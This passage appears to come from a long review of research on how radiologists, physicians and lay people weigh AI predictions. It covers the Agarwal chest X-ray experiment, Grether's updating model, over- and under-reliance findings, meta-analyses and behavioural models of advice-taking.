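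The 78% figure varies by condition and depends on whose judgment counts as the correct answer. The AI outperformed 89% of radiologists on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 43% on pneumothorax, air trapped outside the lung. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel's judgment with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI outperformed 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. The formula that combines the AI's predictions with the radiologists' still did better than the AI alone, at 63% and 65%.

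### What happened when radiologists saw it

Radiologists did respond to the predictions. Showing them the AI's probabilities reduced the distance between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%.

Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy. With the X-ray alone, the gap between their reported probability and the panel's answer (0 or 1) averaged 0.226. The AI increased the gap by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which roughly rules out an improvement of more than 2%. Clinical history reduced the gap by 0.009, or 4.0%.

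The AI shows no large benefit under any of the other definitions of the truth. Its average effect ranges from a slight improvement of 0.006, measured against the panel's average probability, to a worsening of 0.019, measured against participants who had seen only the X-ray. The benefit of clinical history disappears under that last standard, as expected, because knowing the history is unlikely to bring someone closer to the opinion of people who didn't know it.

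The flat average combines cases where the AI helped with cases where it hurt. When the AI gave a probability near zero, seeing it improved the radiologists' estimates. When it gave a middling probability, their estimates and follow-up decisions got worse. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. Predictions within 20 percentage points of the panel's average reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. Those off by more than 80 points increased it by 17, though there were only 371 such readings.

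The gap can grow at middling predictions even when a radiologist reasons well. If a prediction justifies raising an estimate from 5% to 30%, and the radiologist does exactly that, the expected gap grows from 0.32 to 0.42, because 70% of such patients are healthy. But the radiologists' gap didn't shrink over all predictions together, as an ideal reasoner's must. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what an ideal reasoner would have reported on the same cases and found large improvements.

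They report a similar split by the radiologist's own confidence, with the AI helping radiologists who had been unsure and harming those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This result deserves more caution because a radiologist's estimate for one film contains some chance error, so a confident and correct estimate will tend to look worse on a second reading, with or without an AI. Yu and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be in the same data. Weak radiologists appeared to gain much more from the AI when unaided skill and improvement were measured on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they were measured on separate cases. Chance error in the radiologist's first reading can't explain the split by AI prediction in the same way, because the AI gives the same number every time.

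About 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Yu and colleagues couldn't predict which ones from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) had more success using self-knowledge, measured by how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with better self-knowledge gained more, though the association is modest and not statistically significant in some subsets of the data. Across all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, Martin found that the average share of correct calls rose slightly with the AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%.

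### An equation for imperfect updating

To describe what radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the two-weight model mentioned earlier, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log-odds reported with the AI
= *b* · log [ P(s<sup>A</sup> given ω = 1 and s̃) / P(s<sup>A</sup> given ω = 0 and s̃) ]
+ *d* · log-odds(ω = 1 given s<sup>H</sup>)

Here *b* is the weight on the AI's evidence, *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own evidence, which already includes the base rate, and s̃ is what the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the prediction adds. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and sets s̃ to their whole private signal, s<sup>H</sup>. Someone with signal dependence neglect leaves s̃ empty and judges the prediction as if they had never looked at the film.

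The two mistakes are separate. A radiologist can give the AI's evidence too little weight, misjudge what that evidence is, or do both.

Most of this equation has to be estimated, because researchers can't invent the signals in a real X-ray and know how they relate, as they can in a laboratory experiment. The left-hand side is where the radiologist put the slider with the AI prediction on the screen. The last term comes from the same radiologist's slider for the same patient without the AI, so only the 68 radiologists who read patients twice could contribute.

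The AI's evidence is harder to estimate. By Bayes' rule, the log of its likelihood ratio equals the log-odds of disease given both the AI's and the radiologist's signals, minus the log-odds given the radiologist's signal alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the first term with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They trained the trees to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones, and predicted each patient's result with trees that had not trained on that patient. The version with neglect leaves out the radiologist's signal, so it subtracts the log-odds of the base rate from the log-odds given the AI's signal alone.

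This procedure treats the slider as a full summary of what the radiologist saw. More exactly, it assumes that once we know the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the patient's true condition, nothing else in the radiologist's impression would help us predict what the AI will show. This is a strong assumption because two films can both look 40% likely to show an opacity for different reasons, and the AI may be sensitive to only one of those reasons. Some versions weaken the assumption by using the radiologist's probabilities for all of the patient's possible findings instead of just one.

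Each reading also contains random error. The researchers dealt with this by using other radiologists' readings of the same film as an instrument, a stand-in that contains the same information about the patient but different random errors.

They then compared three versions of the equation. The misfit column shows a statistic that grows when a model's leftover errors correlate with information that a correct model would have used.

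| Assumption about the radiologist | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores overlap, considers one finding at a time | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap, considers one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for overlap, considers all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version with neglect fits far better than either alternative. In that version, radiologists give the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would warrant if it were independent, and they give their own evidence nearly full weight.

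For the earlier patient, the base rate was 10%, the radiologist's estimate was 40% and the AI displayed 80%. The right answer was 96% if the evidence is independent. With *b* = 0.26, the AI's factor of 36 shrinks to about 2.5, and with *d* = 0.88, the radiologist's own odds move slightly towards even. The equation then gives 64%, which is between the radiologist's estimate and the AI's prediction and close to their average.

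### Why under-weighting alone can't explain the harm

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight and makes no other mistake adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Suppose the radiologist's own estimate is 15%, the threshold for follow-up is 20%, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 3. The ideal estimate is 35%, which justifies a follow-up. With *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1, the estimate reaches only 19%, so the radiologist misses the benefit of the AI and makes the same decision they would have made without it.

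Agarwal and colleagues prove this in general. If *d* = 1 and *b* is below 1, any change large enough to move the estimate across the threshold would also move an ideal reasoner's estimate across it, so every change of decision agrees with the ideal one. Over-weighting doesn't guarantee this agreement, because the estimate can cross the threshold when an ideal reasoner's would not.

The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1, and the estimate is 0.88. The researchers treat this as close enough, though a *d* below 1 can itself slightly worsen decisions. A radiologist whose own estimate is 18% and who sees a completely uninformative prediction would move to 21% and order an unnecessary follow-up. This only affects cases already near the follow-up threshold, so it is unlikely to explain much.

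Signal dependence neglect can cause much larger errors, because it can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a condition has a base rate of 15%, and a radiologist who sees a cloudy patch estimates a 60% chance of disease. The AI reads the same image and shows 30%. That is twice the base rate, and across all patients it multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.4. But the patch should have raised the AI's prediction too. Suppose that among patients with a patch like this, the AI shows about 30% for one in ten of the sick and four in ten of the healthy. For this radiologist, the prediction is then evidence *against* disease by 4 to 1, and the right estimate is 27%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight goes up to 78%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the radiologist ends at 64%.

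In this example, giving the AI too little weight protects the radiologist from most of the damage. Training radiologists to trust the AI more without addressing overlap would make cases like this one worse.

The same pattern appeared in the experiment. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the cases by how the naive reading of the AI's evidence compared with the correct one, then checked how the gap changed in each group. A negative change is an improvement.

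| Naive reading of the AI's evidence | Share of cases | Observed | Ideal reasoner | Under-weighting only | Under-weighting and neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost nothing, which is the flat average described earlier. The ideal reasoner's changes add up to an improvement of about 0.08, or roughly a third of the gap. Only the model with neglect predicts the correct sign in all three rows. It is much less accurate on the size of the changes, and predicts less than a fifth of the improvement in the first row.

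The 22.5% probably includes some cases that have little to do with overlap. The "correct" update is the change from the radiologist's stated probability to the best available estimate, so it also corrects the radiologist's own mistakes. The radiologists reported an average probability of 23% for findings that the panel judged present in about 15% of cases. For a radiologist who overstates the probability of disease, the correct update is often downward, whatever the AI shows.

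Agarwal and colleagues checked whether such miscalibration affects which model fits best by first correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities. The model with neglect of overlap still fits best, but the weights become *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. Neglect of overlap therefore looks like the more robust finding, since the claim that radiologists discount the AI relative to themselves depends a good deal on using their stated probabilities uncorrected. In a later fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute weak responses to AI mainly to people's overconfidence in their own evidence.

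The researchers did not pre-register this comparison of models. The registry entry for the repeated readings (Agarwal 2022, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*) lists the outcomes and mentions a planned model of over- and under-weighting, but the researchers developed the procedure for choosing between models later. However, the procedure selects the same model when applied to all the findings with AI predictions, and again when applied to the overall judgment of whether the X-ray is abnormal.

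Three candidates are also too few to cover every plausible explanation. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was near zero, which contradicts one rival explanation, that they fear lawsuits and so only revise upwards, taking the higher of their own probability and the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares Grether's equation with updating rules designed for advice from a black box. It also reanalyses the radiologists' data and finds suggestive evidence for some of the behaviour those rules describe. One of these rules may eventually fit better than Grether's equation, but it will still have to account for estimates that move the wrong way.

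### AI alone, radiologist alone, or both

If showing the AI's prediction helps on some cases and harms on others, a hospital could decide case by case whether to show it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy that uses only the AI's prediction to choose among three options: the AI decides, the radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, or the radiologist decides with it. This amounts to comparing *q*, *u* and *w*, as defined earlier, at each level of the AI's prediction, but with some errors counting more than others.

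The policy minimises

*m* × (expected loss from wrong decisions) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

where *m* is the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis. A radiologist costs $10 a patient, roughly what the study paid, and the AI costs nothing. Showing the prediction doesn't save any time, since radiologists took about 4% longer with it. The relative cost of the two kinds of error comes from the radiologists' own follow-up decisions, which imply that a typical radiologist considers a false positive about half as bad as a miss.

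For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, the policy involves radiologists in more cases, up to 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction.

When the AI's predicted probability is below 20%, seeing it helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better still. When the probability is in the middle range, radiologists do better than the AI, especially if they haven't seen its prediction. An advised radiologist is therefore the best choice in only a few cases. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, the most accurate version of the policy makes less serious errors and saves $4.90 per patient.

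The policy would be different if radiologists were ideal reasoners. The share of cases in which they work with the AI would then rise steeply once a miss costs more than $100. Even when a miss costs $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision on those. The argument for separating people from AI therefore depends on the mistakes people make, and would weaken if those mistakes could be corrected.

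This result does not depend on Grether's equation or on the choice between models, because it uses the recorded decisions directly. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated the policy's effect without testing it in practice. In their data, the cases that radiologists read alone were chosen at random. Under the policy, radiologists would receive mainly cases that were difficult for the AI, and would soon realise this. They might then read more carefully or expect disease more often. The calculation also treats each finding separately, but an X-ray may show both an easy finding and a hard one, and a radiologist who opens it to assess one will see both.

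*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) also uses the data for this problem. It takes the readings of separate patients, excludes those with clinical history, and chooses among the same three options, with a fixed charge for consulting a radiologist.

### How far the results reach

CheXpert is an academic system from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 X-rays and works on images of 320 by 320 pixels. Newer systems have had more training data. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one tuned on 384,208 images in its first stage alone. A more accurate AI would give fewer of the intermediate predictions that did harm here. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, a strong enough AI can help even a person who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own, though an AI that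 strong may do better alone.

The display also matters. Radiologists in this experiment saw a list of probabilities but not where on the film the AI had found something. Yu and colleagues suggest that an explanation might help radiologists even when the prediction is wrong. Some newer tools also help write the report, such as the one in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026). Editing a draft is a different task from adjusting a probability, so the weight of 0.26 doesn't carry over to it.

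The participants also knew that the patients were past cases and that nobody's treatment depended on the answer. This doesn't seem to have made them careless. They disagreed with the panel on the two main findings about as often as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a possible $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. The experiment can't show how people adapt to a tool over months of daily use. Participants never learned which of the AI's predictions were right, so they had little chance to find out that a prediction of 30% can be a reason to lower their own estimate.

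## Do experts rely on displayed predictions too much or too little?

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists seemed to give the AI's evidence too little weight. In other experiments, doctors seemed to give advice too much weight, since those who saw wrong advice often gave wrong answers. Both findings are probably right, and they conflict less than they appear to.

Most of these experiments count decisions rather than estimate weights. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the usual definitions, in which over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects these to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which treats misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures. Calling them opposite is a little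 misleading, because one person can often do both, over-relying when the advice is wrong and under-relying when it is right.

### Professionals who follow wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

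| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

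Another problem with reading the table as a measure of harm is that the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same images alone. Some of the ratings in the right-hand column might have been wrong even without a suggestion.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment from July 2026. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that made some mistakes. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal cases the tool wrongly flagged, however, their specificity (the share of normal cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

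The readers were right 39% of the time on both sets of cases with wrong advice, which was a steep fall from their unaided accuracy in one set and an improvement in the other. Without the unaided readings, the two results would have looked the same. It isn't obvious why a false alarm should help. In one normal case that six of the ten readers had wrongly marked when working alone, the tool's highest suspicion score was only 35%, so perhaps a low score reassured them. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only ten readers and they always read unaided first.

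Experts may also rely too much on language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to unmodified recommendations and half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

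The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. But both groups had access to the chatbot, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Some of the gap could exist because the group shown errors missed out on helpful advice, and the trial can't separate this from cases where the errors led physicians away from answers they would have got right alone.

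### Professionals who leave good advice unused

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improves physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study had 50 physicians, and those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

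The physicians would therefore have gained far more by copying the model's answers than they did by consulting it. Medical Economics relates such results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and says this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Other explanations are possible. A physician who doesn't know that the model is better has no particular reason to defer to it, and one who asks it a poor question may never see its best answer.

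In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) observed both too much and too little reliance in one randomised experiment. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with GPT-4's unedited diagnoses, including its errors. When the model was right, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same diagnosis in 81% to 90% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also right. When the model was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. The model alone did better than any group of radiologists.

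How often radiologists matched the model's wrong diagnoses depended on the format of its output. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses matched a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was also the only one clearly more accurate than the radiologists without AI, by 12.2 points. The matching rates are based on very few cases, since the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. Matching the model also doesn't always mean following it, because a radiologist may reach the same wrong diagnosis independently.

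### What the meta-analyses can settle

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

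The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same research group, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

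In a yes-or-no task, someone who sees the AI's answer can score below the AI only by overriding more right answers than wrong ones. The people judging hotel reviews scored 4 points below the AI, so they must have done this. On balance, they relied on the AI too little, but they may also have accepted some of its wrong answers, and the averages don't show how often.

The pooled experiments include doctors, crowdworkers and students. The type of participant made no significant difference, though the results vary so much between experiments that a real difference could be hard to detect. Two later reviews cover clinical work only:

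- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves full complementarity. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Two of these gave an average gain of 4.9 points in combined diagnosis and management scores, but the range predicted for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

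### Four kinds of case

Sorting cases by whether the advice was right and whether the expert's first judgment was right helps show how over-reliance and under-reliance can coexist. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, experts alone are right 80% of the time and the model is right 85% of the time.

| | First judgment right | First judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 700 cases: nothing to change | 150 cases: 60 helpful switches, 90 missed |
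| Advice wrong | 100 cases: 30 harmful switches, 70 avoided | 50 cases: wrong either way |

With advice, these experts get 830 cases right, or 83%. They disagree with the model in 250 cases and switch to its answer in 90, although the model is right in 150. If they can't get better at telling good advice from bad, they should switch every time, which would raise their score to 85%. They therefore rely on the model too little overall, but they also give up 30% of their correct judgments when the model disagrees with them.

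Comparing experts' accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did, can overstate the AI's effect. These experts scored 89% in the top row and 47% in the bottom row, a gap of 42 points. Working alone, they would have scored 82% and 67% on the same two sets of cases, because the model tends to fail on cases that are hard for people too. That 15-point difference, over a third of the gap, would exist without any advice.

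A researcher who looks only at the top-right cell would report that experts reject 60% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. One who reports only overall accuracy would find that the same experts made a modest gain of 3 points.

The number of harmful switches also depends on how often the advice is wrong and in which cases. Suppose an experimenter plants errors in half of the cases, chosen at random, and the experts switch at the same rates as before. They make 40 helpful switches and 120 harmful ones, and their accuracy falls to 72%. A trial like this can show that physicians are vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't show whether a tool that is usually right does net harm.

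Rosbach and colleagues found a similar mixture in professionals in their pathology experiment. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight than their own, and their performance improved overall, but they also changed some correct first judgments after seeing wrong advice.

Lay participants show the mixture more clearly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the right advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. They did not record a judgment before seeing the advice, so these figures cover the two rows of the table but not its four cells.

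Mishra and colleagues also showed participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the car's specifications separately. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The extra detail reduced under-reliance by making people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Even a study that records first judgments can understate over-reliance if it counts cases in which the AI was right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI misled question-answering teams on only 1.7% of the questions they had initially answered correctly. But those questions include ones the AI also got right, where it couldn't have misled anyone. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate was above 10%.

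### Confidence before the advice

People who are unsure of their first answer are much more likely to abandon it when an AI disagrees. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed, students adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%, after allowing for whether the student and the AI were right. The sample is small and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

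This pattern helps explain how an expert can give advice too little weight and still make harmful switches. Suppose an expert picks the more probable of two answers, and the model disagrees with their initial choice. If the model's answer is independent evidence worth 9 to 1, an ideal reasoner would switch whenever their confidence was below 90%. An expert who gives the evidence a quarter of its proper weight in log odds treats it as worth only about 1.7 to 1, and switches only when their confidence is below about 63%. This expert keeps answers they should drop when their confidence is between 63% and 90%, but still loses a correct answer whenever they switch and the model is wrong.

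Confidence gives more protection when it tracks accuracy. The students' average confidence before seeing the AI was 3.66 out of 5, but only 37% of their answers were right. Martin's analysis suggests that this also matters for professionals, since radiologists whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more experience, and those more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. But higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance. One possible reason is that advice makes people more confident. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, randomly assigned lay participants to plan events with or without AI advice. Those who received advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves, even though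 the researchers had removed a key step from each of the AI's plans and people who relied on the advice tended to miss that step. An expert's confidence after seeing a prediction may therefore be partly an effect of the prediction, so researchers studying how confidence affects reliance need to measure it beforehand.

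## Which other models predict when people follow AI advice?

Counts of helpful and harmful switches describe how one group of people responded to one tool. To predict how those people would respond to a more accurate tool, or to the same tool with a different display, researchers need a model of how advice changes a judgment. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists come from one such model. Other models are based on simple averaging, the choice between two answers, trust, or the effort of checking a case. These models can fit average behaviour about equally well but predict that people will change their minds on different cases.

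### Averaging

The oldest approach comes from experiments on advice between people. In the judge-advisor design, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers summarise the response as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 400 umbrellas, an algorithm predicts 600, and the manager settles on 450. The manager has moved 50 of the 200 units towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the two forecasts are and how much they overlap.

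*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reanalyses an experiment that labelled the same advice as either human or AI, and finds that people updated in much the same way under both labels.

When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small adjustment can produce an extreme ratio. If the manager says 400 and the algorithm says 404, a final estimate of 410 gives a weight of 2.5, and 398 gives −0.5. Researchers usually discard small gaps and limit extreme values, and these choices affect the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.41 for a personal AI after dropping gaps below five units and limiting ratios to between 0 and 1. The weight was 0.55 when a single value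 was fitted to all the rounds together, which gives large gaps more influence.

The same average weight can also come from all-or-nothing responses. Suppose doctors all think a disease is 20% likely, an AI predicts 80%, and the average weight on the AI's prediction is 0.4. If every doctor moves 40% of the way, they all end at 44%, and no decisions change if the threshold is 50%. If instead 40% of the doctors adopt the AI's figure and the rest ignore it, 40% of the decisions change.

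One model is that people average the AI's prediction with their own judgment, giving it the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting and found that people are biased towards it. Their participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available, and naive advice weighting raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

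For example, suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 600 umbrellas at each of two shops. The manager's rougher forecast for a normal week is 500 at each, but the manager also knows that a festival will add 300 sales at the second shop, so the manager forecasts 500 and 800. Averaging these with the algorithm's predictions gives 550 and 700. If the algorithm is right about normal weeks, the best forecasts are 600 and 900. Both averages are too low because the manager gave the algorithm too little weight at the first shop, where it had all the relevant information, and too much at the second, where it didn't account for the festival.

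In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%. In a third, encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%. That method gives exactly 600 and 900 in the example. Both remedies address information overlap directly by helping people separate what only they know from what the algorithm has already used.

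### Switches that nobody records

Calculating a weight of advice requires a first estimate, but most workplaces show the prediction along with the case and never record one. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a model that infers what the person would have answered alone. It starts with unaided accuracy, *u*, for a given person and image:

log [ *u* / (1 − *u*) ] = *s* × ability − difficulty

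Here *s* measures how sharply the image separates more able people from less able ones. The model then assumes that a person who already agrees with the AI keeps their answer, and that a person who disagrees switches to the AI's answer with probability α. The probability of a correct final answer is therefore

*u* + (1 − *u*)α when the AI is right
*u*(1 − α) when the AI is wrong

If the model predicts that someone would label an image correctly 60% of the time alone, and they do so 80% of the time when the AI shows the correct label, α must be 0.5. Tejeda and colleagues let α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. The person's own confidence on an advised image is also not observed, so the model estimates it from their confidence when working alone.

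Sixty people classified noisy photographs into 16 categories, alternating between blocks with and without AI advice. Another 75 classified each image on their own before seeing the advice, so researchers could see when they switched answers. The switching patterns that the model inferred for the first group closely matched those observed in the second, and people were fairly good at choosing when to switch. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers report no automation bias in a similar task in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*.

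The match between the groups is encouraging, but it can't be a strict test. Asking for a first answer may change how much people rely on the AI, as it seemed to do with the veterinary radiologists. The model also can't represent a person who sees the AI disagree, looks again and settles on a third answer.

One consequence of the model matters for anyone designing a system. If people switched at the same rate in every disagreement, whoever was right, advised accuracy would be

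*w* = *u* + α(*q* − *u*)

If people switched to the AI's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would always lie between their unaided accuracy and the AI's, so complementarity would be impossible. To beat both, people must switch more often when the AI is right. In the earlier table of 1,000 decisions, experts switched in 36% of disagreements. Switching indiscriminately at that rate would have raised their accuracy from 80% to 81.8%. They reached 83% because they switched in 40% of the disagreements where the model was right and 30% of those where it was wrong.

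### Advice as a nudge, trust as a hidden state

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model advice as something that changes how people weigh the facts of a case. Their 202 participants, recruited online, judged whether patients had diabetes from six features such as age and blood glucose. The model first learns how people weigh these features without help, using a logistic regression with weights **β**. When the AI's recommendation appears with the case, the weights become

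**β** + *c***δ** if the AI says "diabetes"
**β** − *c***δ** if it says "no diabetes"

where *c* is the AI's stated confidence and **δ** is the nudge, which the researchers estimate separately for each person. A positive **δ** describes someone who leans towards the AI's answer and a negative one someone who leans away from it. When people answer before seeing the recommendation, the model estimates two nudges, one for agreement and one for disagreement. When they see only which features mattered most to the AI, the nudge shifts attention towards those features.

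Li and colleagues fitted the nudge model to half of each person's 30 decisions and used it to predict the other half. With immediate advice, it was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the most accurate general-purpose machine-learning method. With delayed advice, the figures were 82.5% and 81.2%. With explanations alone, it was slightly less accurate than the machine-learning method, at 71.5% against 72.8%.

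Part of the nudge model's advantage comes from having already learned from 53 people who worked without AI, while the general-purpose methods had to learn each person's behaviour from about 15 decisions. Oddly, because the nudge multiplies the features, the equation also implies that advice has more effect on decisions about patients whose features have high values, and no effect when a patient has the lowest value on every feature.

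This model treats each case separately, so it can't represent someone who loses faith in the AI after a bad mistake. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that most models treat reliance as a calculation of costs and benefits, although psychological theory suggests that emotions such as trust often drive it. They use a Markov model, in which a person's next state depends on their current one. In a simple version, a person's trust is either high or low but can't be observed directly. Each state has its own probability of following advice, and experience changes the chance of moving between them. Suppose someone follows 90% of advice when trust is high and 40% when it is low, and an obvious AI error has a 50% chance of moving them from high to low. If their trust was high before the error, the chance that they follow the next piece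 of advice falls from 90% to 65%.

People may also use different decision processes, in which case a single set of average parameters might not describe any of them. *Mix and Match* models the population as a mixture of types, each with its own decision process, and infers a person's type from a limited number of decisions.

### Whether to update at all

Two-stage models estimate separately whether a person changes their judgment and how far they move if they do. In a theoretical example from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), a decision-maker considers an algorithm only if its error rate is lower than their own by some minimum amount. They then use its advice with a probability that depends on the size of the difference.

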